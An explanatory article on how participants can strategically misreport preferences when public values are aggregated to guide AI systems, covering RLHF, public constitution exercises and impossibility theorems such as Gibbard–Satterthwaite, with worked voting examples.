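# Strategic misreporting when public values are aggregated to guide AI

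## How stated values become AI guidance, and what counts as misreporting

Strategic misreporting means giving an answer that differs from what one believes, in the hope of getting a better result from a collective decision. Voters do it when they abandon a favourite who cannot win and vote for whichever of the two front-runners they dislike less. The subject belongs to social choice theory, a field between economics, philosophy and political science that studies how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It has recently become relevant to AI because developers and researchers have begun to ask large numbers of people how an AI system should behave and to merge the answers into guidance for the system.

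People who use a chatbot disagree about politics, religion and what counts as harmful, and somebody has to decide how it answers them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes a growing consensus that developers should not decide this alone. *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (Baum, 2024) adds that some designers may simply want to hand the ethical decisions over to society at large.

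A participant is anyone whose stated values, votes or ratings enter the procedure. A report is what the participant submits, such as a ranking, a vote, a rating, a comparison or a paragraph of opinion. The aggregation rule is the procedure that turns the reports into one outcome, such as a chosen principle, a ranking or a trained model.

The choice of voting rule can determine the outcome even when every report is honest. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example in which 23 voters honestly rank three options, A, B and C. Instant runoff, which repeatedly eliminates the option with the fewest first places, elects A. Ranked pairs, which works from head-to-head majorities, elects B. The Borda count, which gives each option two points for every first place, one for every second place and none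 for a last place, elects C. A participant who sees how much the result depends on the details of the count can also see that a different ballot might have produced a different winner.

### Comparing outputs

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the most widely used way to bring people's judgments into an AI system, though it doesn't look like voting. A developer shows people two outputs of a language model for the same prompt and asks which they prefer. People who compare outputs this way, or rate them in some other way, are called annotators. The developer then fits a reward model, a learned function that scores every output, so that the outputs annotators preferred tend to score higher. Finally, the developer trains the language model further, by trial and error, to produce high-scoring outputs.

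Many versions rest on the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that an annotator prefers output A to output B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

For a single pair considered alone, if 70 of 100 annotators prefer A, the best-fitting score gap is ln(70/30), or about 0.85. If five more had picked A, the gap would be ln(75/25), or about 1.10. So each comparison, even an insincere one, shifts the scores a little.

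The method assumes that one true scoring exists and that annotators' choices reflect it, with some noise. When annotators hold different values, the method blends those values in a way nobody chose. Conitzer and colleagues call this an opaque or flawed form of preference aggregation, and it behaves much like a Borda count.

### Voting on principles

Constitutional AI moves the human input earlier, to the point where the developer writes a list of principles, the constitution. A language model criticises and revises its own answers according to those principles, and a model also uses the principles to compare answers, as human annotators do in RLHF. Whoever picks the principles therefore has a good deal of influence over what the trained model does.

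In 2023 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project asked members of the public to help choose rules for an AI chatbot. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Participants used Polis, an open-source platform where people vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements and add their own. Huang and colleagues recruited 1,002 US adults, roughly representative by age, gender, income and region, and screened out people who had never come across generative AI. Each participant had to cast 30 votes before adding a statement. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

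The team then edited the statements by hand, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful remarks and proposals that no constitution could carry out, such as having the AI report illegal activity. This left 275 statements, which the team ranked by a score that is higher when different opinion groups agree. It took statements from the top of the ranking until it had 95 distinct ideas, to match the number in Anthropic's own constitution at the time. The cut-off score was 0.723 on a scale from 0 to 1. The team merged near-duplicates and rewrote each remaining statement as an instruction, so that "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". Axios' *Anthropic tests AI rules for the people, by the people* (2023) gives the final count as 75 public principles, compared with 58 in Anthropic's list.

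The researchers then trained two models that differed only in their constitution. The public constitution shared about half its concepts with Anthropic's but put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility. The model trained on it showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test and did equally well at mathematics and language understanding. Human raters found the two models about equally helpful but rated the one trained on Anthropic's constitution as more harmless, by a margin that barely reached statistical significance. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained the evidence at length, while Anthropic's declined to answer. The researchers wrote their test prompts to bring out such contrasts, and they had no direct measure of how closely a model follows its constitution. Still, the public's votes seem to have affected how a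 working model behaved, so dishonest votes could have affected it too.

A participant with an agenda could influence the result here by voting or by adding statements. Merging duplicates makes it less effective to submit the same idea repeatedly in different words. It does not stop a participant from voting "disagree" on a statement they find acceptable in order to help a rival statement get selected.

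### Drafting a common statement

A language model can also write the options. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine drafts statements meant to capture a group's common ground. In experiments with 5,734 participants in all, people preferred its statements to those of human mediators, according to *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), the paper that introduced the system.

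Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, describe the procedure. A group of up to five people gets a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, and each member writes a short opinion. A language model drafts perhaps 32 candidate group statements. A personalised reward model uses each member's opinion to predict how that member would rank the drafts. Before any member has voted, an aggregation rule combines the predicted rankings, and only the winning draft, or the top few, goes to the group. The members then rank the statements they see, and the rule picks a winner again. They critique the winner, the language model drafts revised statements, and the members rank those. Finally, they choose between the first winner and the winning revised statement. A round takes about 15 minutes.

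The rule, the Schulze method, compares every pair of options by the number of people who prefer one to the other. An option that beats all others head to head wins. If the majorities run in a circle (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A), the method compares chains of victories. A chain's strength is the strength of its narrowest victory, and the winner is the option whose strongest chain to each rival is stronger than the rival's strongest chain back.

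An earlier version of the system added up predicted degrees of approval instead. Tessler and colleagues point out that this design is more vulnerable to participants who dramatically overstate how much they like or dislike an option. Participants can't exaggerate the strength of their preferences in a ranking, but they can still put options in a false order. They can also misreport their views in their written opinions and critiques. Someone who writes a harsher opinion than they hold may shift the ranking that the reward model predicts for them. One such person supplies a fifth of all the input in a group of five, but would have very little effect among 1,002 voters on Polis.

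### Public input in 2025 and 2026

Those two exercises were early research projects. Developers have kept consulting the public since, but the answers are tied less directly to a model's guidance than they were in the Polis exercise.

OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a new version in February of that year and mentioned pilot studies in which around 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules. OpenAI published results in August in *Collective alignment* (2025). About 1,000 participants in 19 countries each looked at 5 to 20 prompts on subjects where the best answer is a matter of opinion. They ranked four responses to each prompt and explained their rankings. An AI model ranked the same responses according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. Disagreements were concentrated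 in political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

Researchers drafted changes to the Spec based on those gaps, and a reasoning model did the same in parallel. OpenAI then reviewed the drafts internally, weighing the crowd's preferences against its safety policy, products already in development and risks that no ranking of single answers could show, such as mass political manipulation. It adopted some changes, deferred others and set some aside. It did not take the final wording back to the participants.

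Other companies have used public deliberation. In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab brought together 503 people from the United States and India to discuss AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft took part. According to the lab's *People Shaping AI*, participants received balanced briefing material, questioned experts and talked in small groups, and the lab planned another forum for 2026. One finding in Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* is that people accept more autonomy for agents in medical or financial tasks if the user must give final approval.

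Anthropic has moved towards surveys and expert reviewers. Anthropic (2026) published the answers of 51,993 Americans about their hopes and fears for AI. Only 15% said they trusted AI companies to decide how the technology develops. This was opinion research, and respondents did not vote on principles. *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company overhauled its old list in January 2026, producing the constitution that Claude now follows. More than a dozen outsiders reviewed the new text, including a California judge and a Vatican official, according to *One effort to safeguard humanity* (Harvard Gazette, 2026). One reviewer, the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, observed that Anthropic does not present it as a constitution that flows from the governed.

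Kris Rose, who once worked on public engagement at Meta, writes in *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) that companies and governments saw many of the first such projects as "nice to have" and kept them apart from core governance. That fits the record above. Where public input led to changes at OpenAI, people inside the company decided how to use the reports and could ignore whatever looked odd. This limits what both liars and honest participants can achieve today. Binding a developer more closely to the outcome of a fixed rule would give the public real power, but it would also increase what a well-aimed false report could achieve.

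### What is a misreport, and what isn't

A participant misreports when they state a view that differs from their real one in order to change the outcome. This definition excludes many other things that can distort a result.

Inaccurate reports can also come from honest error. When Huang and colleagues piloted their exercise without example statements, confused participants proposed rules that had nothing to do with a chatbot's behaviour, but they weren't trying to manipulate the result. Errors can also occur after the participant has finished, as when the Habermas Machine mispredicts someone's ranking. Tessler and colleagues worry that this will happen more often to people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. The result may be as bad for the person concerned as if a rival had cheated, but the remedy is a clearer question or a better prediction, and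 a better voting rule would not help.

Real changes of mind don't count as misreporting either. Groups were less divided after talking through the Habermas Machine. A participant who changed their mind during the discussion and ranks the statements accordingly is reporting truthfully. So is someone persuaded by an advertising campaign, even a dishonest one.

The people who design the exercise can also influence its result. Huang's team wrote 21 seed statements to start the voting, and OpenAI chose the prompts and the four responses to each. Someone had to make these choices, but a designer who made them to produce a favoured result would be rigging the procedure, and sincere answers from every participant might not correct this.

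Baum's scheme covers all of these cases. He defines manipulation very broadly, as any action that alters the aggregate values of society so that the resulting choice suits the manipulator better. Teaching ethics counts under this definition, and Baum does not assume that manipulation is always bad. He classifies manipulation by what it interferes with and when. The target may be standing (whose values count), measurement (how the system finds out what those people value) or aggregation (how it combines the values), and the interference may happen while the system is being designed or while it is in use. A designer can give standing only to allies, put loaded questions in the survey, or skew the aggregation method, much as politicians gerrymander electoral districts. Once the design is fixed, an outsider can still manipulate standing by keeping people from taking part, or even by killing them,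 and can manipulate measurement by pressuring people to adopt different values.

Baum also places tactical voting, his term for misreporting by voters, under measurement during use. A tactical voter interferes only with the measurement of their own values. Baum regrets that social choice theorists have put so much effort into this one part of his scheme and so little into the rest. He is right, since a rule under which nobody can gain by misreporting doesn't protect against a loaded questionnaire. But the great advantage of the narrow problem is that one can hold the participants, their values and the rule fixed and work out exactly who gains from which false report.

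Spotting a misreport in real data is much harder, because the definition depends on a voter's private view and motive, and a vote shows neither. A ballot that ranks a popular option last may come from someone voting strategically or from someone who detests that option. Whether anyone misreported in the exercises above is therefore a separate empirical question.

### A hundred people and one request

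Suppose a user asks a chatbot for something contested, say the exact doses at which common painkillers become dangerous. The developer puts three policies to 100 participants: give a full answer, give a shorter answer with a warning, or refuse. It will use the Borda count with 2, 1 and 0 points. These are the participants' real preferences:

- 48 people rank the full answer first, the warning second and refusal last.
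- 40 people rank the warning first, the full answer second and refusal last.
- 12 people rank refusal first, the warning second and the full answer last.

If everyone is honest, the full answer gets 2 × 48 + 1 × 40 = 136 points. The warning gets 1 × 48 + 2 × 40 + 1 × 12 = 140 points and wins. Refusal gets 24, all from its 12 supporters.

The full answer is only four points behind the warning. The 48 cannot give it more points, since they already rank it first, but they can take points from the warning by falsely ranking it last, which voting theorists call burying. If five of them do this, the warning loses five points, refusal gains five, and the full answer wins by 136 to 135.

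| Who misreports | Full answer | Warning | Refusal | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 136 | 140 | 24 | Warning |
| 5 of the 48 bury the warning | 136 | 135 | 29 | Full answer |
| The same 5, and 2 of the 40 bury the full answer | 134 | 135 | 31 | Warning |
| All 48 and all 40 bury their rival | 96 | 92 | 112 | Refusal |

The other camp can misreport too. If two of its 40 members rank the full answer last, they cancel the effect of the five. If everyone in both camps ranks the other camp's favorite last, refusal wins with 112 points, although 88 of the 100 people like it least.

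That outcome requires some bad guesses. If the 40 had known that all 48 would bury the warning, they would have done better to vote honestly, because the full answer, their second choice, would have won with 136 points. Burying the full answer could not have saved the warning, which still trails it 92 to 96 when all 40 do so, and refusal takes the lead once 33 of them do. But people who fill in their ballots at the same time don't know how the others will vote. Each camp may reason that the other is about to cheat, and refusal then wins even though hardly anybody but the 12 wanted it.

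The five participants in the second row form a coalition, a set of participants who coordinate their reports. All five gain because each truly prefers the full answer to the warning. A rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition can make all its members better off by misreporting, so this example shows that the Borda count is not group-strategyproof.

A rule is strategyproof if no single participant can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report. The Borda count fails this test, even though no one person among the 48 can change the winner alone when the totals are 140 and 136. If four of the 48 bury the warning, making both totals 136, and the developer's tie-break favours the warning, a fifth person can change the winner alone and get a better result by lying. Since a coalition may have just one member, every group-strategyproof rule is also strategyproof, but a group can still manipulate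 some strategyproof rules.

The number of people who must misreport to change the result depends on the voting rule. Under the Schulze method, the warning also wins the honest vote, because it beats the full answer by 52 to 48 and refusal by 88 to 12. Five people burying the warning would not change that result. Supporters of the full answer would have to create a cycle in which refusal beats the warning by more than the warning beats the full answer, so at least 41 of the 48 would have to bury the warning.

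## Theorems that rule out a fully strategyproof rule

Replacing the Borda count with the Schulze method raised the number of people who had to misreport to overturn the painkiller vote from five to 41. In 1961 the philosopher Michael Dummett and the mathematician Robin Farquharson conjectured that no reasonable voting system can remove the opportunity for strategic misreporting altogether. The philosopher Allan Gibbard proved this in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), and the economist Mark Satterthwaite published an independent proof in 1975.

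### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

Suppose a rule asks each participant to rank all the options, accepts every possible ranking, and picks exactly one winner without using chance. If the rule is strategyproof and at least three options can win, depending on the ballots, then it is dictatorial, meaning that one fixed participant always gets their favourite among the options that can win.

Conitzer and Walsh, in *Barriers to Manipulation in Voting*, give an example with three voters and the plurality rule, under which the option with the most first places wins and alphabetical order breaks ties. One voter puts A first and another puts B first. The third prefers C to B and B to A. If the third voter reports honestly, the three options tie and A wins, which is the result that voter likes least. If the third voter puts B first instead, B wins. The theorem shows that every rule of this type,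 unless it has a dictator, lets some voter gain by misreporting in at least one election.

Changing the type of ballot doesn't avoid the problem. Gibbard derived the result from a more general theorem about any procedure in which people's actions together determine an outcome. The action could be a ranking, scores from 0 to 10, comparisons between AI outputs or a written opinion. If the procedure uses no chance, can end in three or more outcomes and has no dictator, some participant with some set of preferences has no action that is best whatever the others do. That participant has to guess what everyone else will submit before deciding what to submit.

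### Why it is true

*A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (Ninjbat, 2018) gives a short proof modelled on the economist Amartya Sen's proof of Arrow's theorem, an older impossibility result about combining rankings. The proof starts with a group of participants that can control the outcome, then shows that a smaller group can always do the same, until the group has one member. Slightly rearranged, the argument goes as follows.

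Suppose a rule is strategyproof, every option can win, and A wins on some set of ballots. If one participant changes their ballot but keeps A above everything they had ranked below it, A still wins. To see why, suppose B won instead. If the old ballot ranked B above A, a participant whose real preferences match the old ballot would gain by submitting the new one. If the old ballot ranked B below A, so does the new one, and a participant whose real preferences match the new ballot would gain by submitting the old one. A strategyproof rule allows neither kind of gain. So a winning option keeps winning when ballots change, as long as no option ranked below it on any ballot moves above it.

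It follows that B can't win when everyone ranks A above B. A wins on some set of ballots, and it still wins if everyone moves it to the top and reorders the rest in any way. So A wins whenever everyone ranks it first. If B won even though everyone ranked A above it, then moving A to the top of every ballot would put nothing new above B, and B would still win. But A must win when everyone ranks it first, which is a contradiction.

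A group can block if an option always loses when all the group's members rank the same other option above it. The last paragraph shows that the set of all participants can block. For smaller groups there is a simple test. Suppose A wins on one occasion when the group's members all rank A above C and everyone else ranks C above A. Then C loses every time the whole group ranks A above C. The proof uses a set of ballots on which the members put A first and C second, while everyone else puts C first and A second. Starting from the occasion when A won, people can switch to these ballots without any option overtaking A on anyone's ballot, so A wins on them. If C had ever won while the whole group ranked A above it, people could also switch from there to these same ballots without any option overtaking C, so C would win on them too. The rule picks only one winner, so C can never win when the whole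 group ranks A above it.

A group that controls this one pair also controls every other pair. Suppose the members rank A, C, B and everyone else ranks C, B, A, with any other options at the bottom. B loses because everyone ranks C above it, and C loses because the whole group ranks A above it. So A wins, although only the group ranks A above B, and by the test B now loses whenever the whole group ranks A above it. If the members instead rank B, A, C and everyone else ranks C, B, A, the same reasoning shows that C loses whenever the whole group ranks B above it. Repeating these two steps covers all pairs, so a single win that meets the test is enough to show that a group can block.

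It remains to shrink the group. Take any group of two or more people that can block, divide it into two parts, and consider these ballots, with any other options at the bottom:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| One part of the group | A | B | C |
| The other part | C | A | B |
| Everyone outside the group | B | C | A |

The whole group ranks A above B, so B loses and the winner must be A or C. If A wins, the people in the first row can block on their own, because only they rank A above C. If C wins, the people in the second row can block on their own, because only they rank C above B. Repeating this division, starting with all the participants, eventually leaves one person who can block alone. Every option except this person's first choice then loses, so the rule has a dictator.

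### What each condition does

The table needs three options, so the proof doesn't apply when there are only two. Majority voting is then strategyproof, because voting for the option one likes less can only help it win. If the developer had offered only the full answer and the warning in the painkiller vote, nobody could have gained by lying, and the warning would have won by 52 to 48. But somebody would have had to decide to leave out refusal. A series of two-way votes doesn't avoid the problem, because the series as a whole can still have three possible winners. Making one of four options unwinnable doesn't avoid it either, because the other three can still win.

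The proof also uses ballots of every kind, including the circular pattern in the table. It fails when the options lie on a line and everyone's preferences are single-peaked, and choosing the median participant's favourite is then strategyproof. Botan (2021), in *Strategyproof Social Choice for Restricted Domains*, points out that such results assume the rule rejects ballots that don't fit the required pattern. The policies in the painkiller vote lie on a line, from full answer through warning to refusal, and the ballots that ranked the warning last are not single-peaked. Rejecting them would have stopped the five conspirators, but it would also have forced anyone who sincerely liked the warning least to submit a false ballot, which is Conitzer and Walsh's objection.

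A dictatorship is strategyproof because the dictator gets their favourite by reporting it, and nobody else can change the outcome. Dropping the strategyproofness requirement allows the Borda count, the Schulze method and every other familiar rule. The requirements of a single winner and no element of chance look more like technicalities, so people have tried hardest to avoid the impossibility by relaxing those two.

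### Drawing lots

A rule that involves chance uses the ballots to give each option a probability. Whether a person benefits from lying under such a rule depends on the strength of their preferences as well as their ranking. Conitzer and Walsh give the example of a person who prefers A to B and B to C. If the person values the three at 3, 2 and 0, B for certain is better than a coin toss between A and C, which is worth 1.5 on average. If the values are 3, 1 and 0, the coin toss is better.

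Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, calls such a rule strategyproof only if no participant can ever raise their expected utility by misreporting, whatever strengths of feeling lie behind their ranking. Rules like this exist. One puts all the ballots in a hat, draws one and picks the option at the top of it. Another draws two options from a hat and lets the ballots decide between them by majority. With the honest ballots from the painkiller vote, the two rules give these chances:

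| | Full answer | Warning | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw one ballot | 48% | 40% | 12% |
| Draw two options, then take the majority | 33% | 67% | 0% |

A rule can also pick between the two procedures by coin toss. By Gibbard's theorem, every strategyproof rule that uses chance is a lottery over simpler rules, each of which either depends on only one participant's report or can choose only between two fixed options.

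This is because a strategyproof rule limits what can happen when a participant swaps two neighbouring options on their ballot. If they move B from just below A to just above it, probability can shift only from A to B. If the swap also changed the chance of a third option, or made B less likely, a participant with certain strengths of preference could gain by falsely swapping two neighbouring options. Gibbard uses this to break any strategyproof rule into parts that each respond either to a single ballot or only to how people compare a single pair of options.

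Drawing two options can exclude one that everyone prefers. If all 100 people thought the warning was the best of three policies, the draw would still leave it out a third of the time, and the rule would choose something everyone likes less. If we require that an option have no chance of winning when everyone prefers some other option, and there are at least three options, the only strategyproof rules left are random dictatorships, which pick a participant with fixed probabilities and adopt that person's favourite. Gibbard credits this corollary to the economist Hugo Sonnenschein.

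Random dictatorship can still miss a compromise that everyone prefers. Suppose two people have different favourites, each worth 1 to the person who favours it and 0 to the other, and a third option is worth 0.9 to both. Drawing a ballot gives each person 0.5 on average, while choosing the third option would give both 0.9 for certain. Gibbard shows that a strategyproof rule that never chooses a lottery when everyone would prefer another one must have an ordinary dictator.

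Gibbard thought all these rules "grossly defective" as ways of making community decisions, while Conitzer and Walsh describe some of them as perhaps not entirely unreasonable. Whether such a rule is acceptable probably depends on the stakes. Drawing a ballot at random treats everyone equally and gives nobody a reason to lie, which may be enough for a small decision. But in the painkiller vote, it would give refusal, the least popular policy, a 12% chance of applying to every user.

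### Letting several options win

A rule could also return a set of tied winners. Gibbard holds that it makes no sense to ask whether people can manipulate such a rule without asking how ties are broken. If alphabetical order breaks them, the whole procedure picks one winner without chance, so the 1973 theorem applies, while the 1977 theorem covers ties broken by lottery.

The political scientists John Duggan and Thomas Schwartz showed that few rules are strategyproof even when the tie-break is unknown. Whether a participant gains from a change in the winning set depends on how they compare sets. Duggan and Schwartz consider an optimist, who judges a set by its best option, and a pessimist, who judges it by its worst. Suppose there are at least three options, the rule treats all participants alike, and any option can win outright. Then either some optimist or pessimist can gain by misreporting,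 or the winning set always contains every participant's favourite.

The rule that returns every option ranked first by at least one voter resists both kinds of lie. An optimist's favourite is already in the set, and a pessimist can't remove an option that someone else ranks first. But in the painkiller vote the rule would return all three policies, which wouldn't help the developer decide.

People may compare sets in other ways. Conitzer and Walsh report results by the computer scientist Felix Brandt and a colleague showing that several set-valued rules are strategyproof under different assumptions about these comparisons. These results only help if nobody has settled how to choose a single option from the set, and if participants respond to that uncertainty as the theory assumes. A developer that publishes its whole procedure in advance, including the tie-break, loses that protection.

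### Ranking all the options

Some exercises aim for a complete ranking rather than one winner. The Polis exercise, for instance, ranked 275 statements before principles were taken from the top. A ranking holds much more information than a single winner, so participants who can't get everything they want might still get a fair share of it and have less reason to lie.

Lederer (2026), in *The Impossibility of Strategyproof Rank Aggregation*, tests this hope. The test needs a definition of a gain, because a ballot that ranks A, B, C doesn't show whether the participant would prefer B, A, C or C, A, B as the result. Lederer uses the Kemeny distance, the number of pairs of options that two rankings put in opposite orders. A participant gains if a misreport brings the final ranking closer to their true ranking by this measure.

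The Kemeny rule, the best-known rule in this area, picks the ranking with the smallest total distance to the ballots. In Lederer's example, five voters submit ABCD, CDAB, DBAC, BCDA and ADCB, and the rule returns DABC. This result differs from the fourth voter's real ranking, BCDA, on four of the six pairs. If that voter submits CBDA instead, the rule returns CDAB, which differs from the voter's real ranking on three pairs.

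Lederer proves that, for certain numbers of options and voters, no strategyproof rule meets both of two mild conditions, anonymity and unanimity. Anonymity means that it makes no difference who submitted which ballot. Unanimity means that if every voter ranks one option above another, the final ranking does too. The result holds if there are five or more options and an even number of voters, or four options and a multiple of four voters.

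Lederer did much of the proof by computer. With two voters and five options there are 14,400 possible sets of ballots, and the rule has to assign one of 120 rankings to each. Lederer wrote the conditions as a logical formula with 227,880 variables and over 59 million clauses, which some assignment of true and false could satisfy only if a suitable rule existed. A SAT solver, a program that searches for such assignments, took less than a minute to establish that there is none. It found the same for four voters and four options. These two cases extend to larger ones by ordinary reasoning. A suitable rule for six options would give one for five, by adding a dummy option at the bottom of every ballot, and a suitable rule for four voters would give one for two, by counting each ballot twice.

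A written-out proof of the two-voter case takes up more than 20 pages and applies strategyproofness over 3,000 times, so few people will check it by hand. Isabelle, a program that verifies each logical step of a proof, confirmed the whole theorem.

The result doesn't hold in every case. With three options, the Kemeny rule is strategyproof, given a suitable tie-break. With four options and three or five voters, a computer search found rules that meet all the conditions. However, with four options and at least three voters, odd or even, no rule is strategyproof if it must return the majority ranking whenever the head-to-head majorities form a consistent order. Rules that treat voters unequally can also meet the other conditions without giving one voter all the power, unlike in the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem.

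Lederer also asks how much a voter can gain by lying, measured by the number of pairs of options on which the final ranking agrees with the voter. Under the Borda count and similar scoring rules, a voter who agrees with the result on no pair can sometimes get it to agree on some pairs by lying, so the proportional gain has no limit. Under the Kemeny rule with ten options, a lie can multiply the number of agreed pairs by at least 35. A rule that ranks options by the worst place any voter gives them limits this factor to 8.

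These results assume the Kemeny distance, which gives every pair of alternatives the same weight. A participant in the Polis exercise would have had more reason to care whether a favourite statement was selected than whether the statements in 240th and 241st place were in the right order. Lederer leaves open whether attractive strategyproof rules exist when higher places count for more. If only the top place counts, the problem becomes the original one of choosing a single winner.

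### Voting on linked statements

The public constitution came out of votes on separate statements, and adopting each statement that a majority supports works well for such votes. *Aggregation*, a chapter of a Stanford textbook, explains that voting issue by issue is strategyproof if preferences are separable, meaning that whether a person wants a statement included doesn't depend on which others are included. A false vote on a statement can then only move the result on it away from what the voter wants. The chapter warns that preferences about AI are often not separable, since a very helpful answer may carry some risk of harm.

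Logical links between statements create a further problem. Suppose three people judge a chatbot's answer. They all accept that the chatbot should withhold the information if and only if two statements are true: the information is hazardous, and hazardous information should be withheld.

| | This information is hazardous | Hazardous information should be withheld | Withhold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
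| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each person is consistent, but the majority accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion that follows from them. One way to repair this is to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from the results, which here means withholding the information. The second person, who doesn't want that, can prevent it by falsely denying that the information is hazardous, so that the first premise fails by two votes to one. The third person could also prevent it by falsely denying that hazardous information should be withheld.

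*Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) studies this kind of voting and separates the opportunity to manipulate from the motive. A rule leaves no opportunity if the result on each statement depends only on the votes on that statement, and extra votes for a statement never cause it to be rejected. Deciding the conclusion from votes on the premises doesn't meet the first condition, because a vote on one statement can change the result on another.

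Someone who cares only about the chatbot's answer has a reason to use this opportunity and deny a premise they believe, but someone who mainly wants the group to accept the right reasons does not. Dietrich and List find that if everyone cares only about the answer, voting on premises and voting directly on the conclusion lead to the same judgments in equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing their own vote. In the example, the chatbot would give the information under both methods. An earlier version of the paper, *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (2005), notes that voting on the conclusion alone is strategyproof but leaves the group without any judgment on the reasons.

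That is a loss for a developer who wants principles that cover future cases. A constitution works much like a set of premises, since people vote on general statements and the model draws conclusions from them. A participant who wants a particular conclusion may therefore vote against a principle they sincerely hold.

Dietrich and List prove an impossibility theorem for judgments that resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem. It applies only when the statements have enough logical links. The three statements in the table still allow a strategyproof rule without a dictator, which is to accept a statement only if everyone accepts it. The results are then always consistent, and a vote on one statement never affects the result for another. But a single person can stop the chatbot from withholding anything. With denser links, this rule no longer works, and only a dictatorship does.

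### What the theorems leave open

A rule is manipulable if even one combination of ballots lets a voter gain by misreporting. A hundred people can rank three options in 6^100 different combinations, and the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem would be true if lying helped a voter in only one of them. The theorem does not show how often lying helps, although later quantitative versions do.

The theorem also doesn't show that anyone would find the lie. In the standard version of this problem, a manipulator already knows everyone else's ballot and looks for one that makes a chosen option win. Conitzer and Walsh describe a method that works quickly for plurality and the Borda count. The manipulator ranks the chosen option first, then fills each later place with any option that can go there without beating it. For instant runoff and ranked pairs the task is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large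 case quickly. With only three policies on the ballot this hardly matters, because the manipulator can try all six rankings. A more ordinary difficulty in a real consultation is that participants don't know how the others will vote.

How much harm strategic voting does is also an open question, and some theorists think democrats shouldn't worry about it at all. Conitzer and Walsh disagree. A popular option can lose because everyone expects it to, and the organisers may never find out how popular it was. People who know how others are likely to vote get more influence, and everyone spends time guessing how others will vote when they could have put that effort to better use. The harm varies enormously from case to case. In the painkiller vote, burying by five people led to a policy that most could accept, while burying by both camps led to the least popular one.

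## Strategyproof rules and what they cost

A developer can use a strategyproof rule that has no dictator, but every such rule has drawbacks. Some work only if people's preferences have a particular shape, and others leave the decision partly to chance. All of them discard information that could have led to a better outcome.

### The median on a line

Some questions about an AI system concern a single quantity, such as how cautious it should be on a scale from 0 to 100. Many people probably have single-peaked preferences on such questions, meaning they have one ideal level and, on either side of it, like levels less the further away they are. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) gives the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20%. It would be surprising if this politician ranked 70% second and 40% third.

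Suppose five participants have ideal levels of caution of 20, 30, 40, 70 and 90. If the developer adopts the mean of their reports, honest reports produce a level of 50. The person at 70 can raise it to 56 by reporting 100. The others can exaggerate too. If the people at 70 and 90 report 100 and the other three report 0, the mean is 40, and nobody can gain by changing their report.

Now suppose the developer adopts the median, the middle report when all five are in order. With honest reports, the median is 40. The person at 70 gains nothing by reporting 100, because the median is still 40. They could change it only by reporting a number below 40, which would lower it when they want it higher. Likewise, the people at 20 and 30 could only raise it, when they want it lower. The person at 40 already has their ideal level.

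Coalitions fail for a similar reason. Three of the five have ideals of 40 or less, so the median can't rise above 40 unless at least one of them reports more than that, and that person would like the result less. Lowering the median likewise requires someone whose ideal is 40 or more to report a level below 40. Every coalition that can change the result therefore has a member who would be worse off, which makes the median group-strategyproof.

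The honest preferences in the painkiller vote were single-peaked on the line from full answer to refusal. With 48, 40 and 12 people favouring the three policies, the two people in the middle of the order both favour the warning, so the median rule chooses it. The five people who buried the warning under the Borda count cannot do that here, because the median rule uses only each person's favourite.

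The economist Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that the median belongs to a larger family. The developer adds some fixed votes, one fewer than the number of participants, and takes the median of the reports and fixed votes together. Moulin's theorem, as *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* presents it, is that these are the only strategyproof rules on a line that treat all participants alike and never choose a level when everyone prefers another. They are all group-strategyproof too. With the five participants above, the developer has four fixed votes to place:

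| Fixed votes | Result |
|---|---|
| Two at 0, two at 100 | 40, the ordinary median |
| All at 100 | 90, the highest report |
| One at 0, three at 100 | 70, the second-highest report |
| All at 0 | 20, the lowest report |
| 20, 40, 60 and 80 | 40 |

Fixed votes let the developer decide in advance how many people it takes to insist on more caution. One person is enough if all four fixed votes are at 100, and two are needed if only three are.

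The evenly spread votes in the last row protect minorities. If three people wanted 0 and two wanted 100, the ordinary median would be 0 and the minority would get nothing. With the evenly spread votes, the result would be 40, in proportion to the minority's two-fifths share of the group. *New Characterizations of Strategy-Proofness under Single-Peakedness* (2021) cites a proof that this is the only strategyproof rule for dividing a budget between two uses that is proportional in this sense, treats everyone alike and has no sudden jumps.

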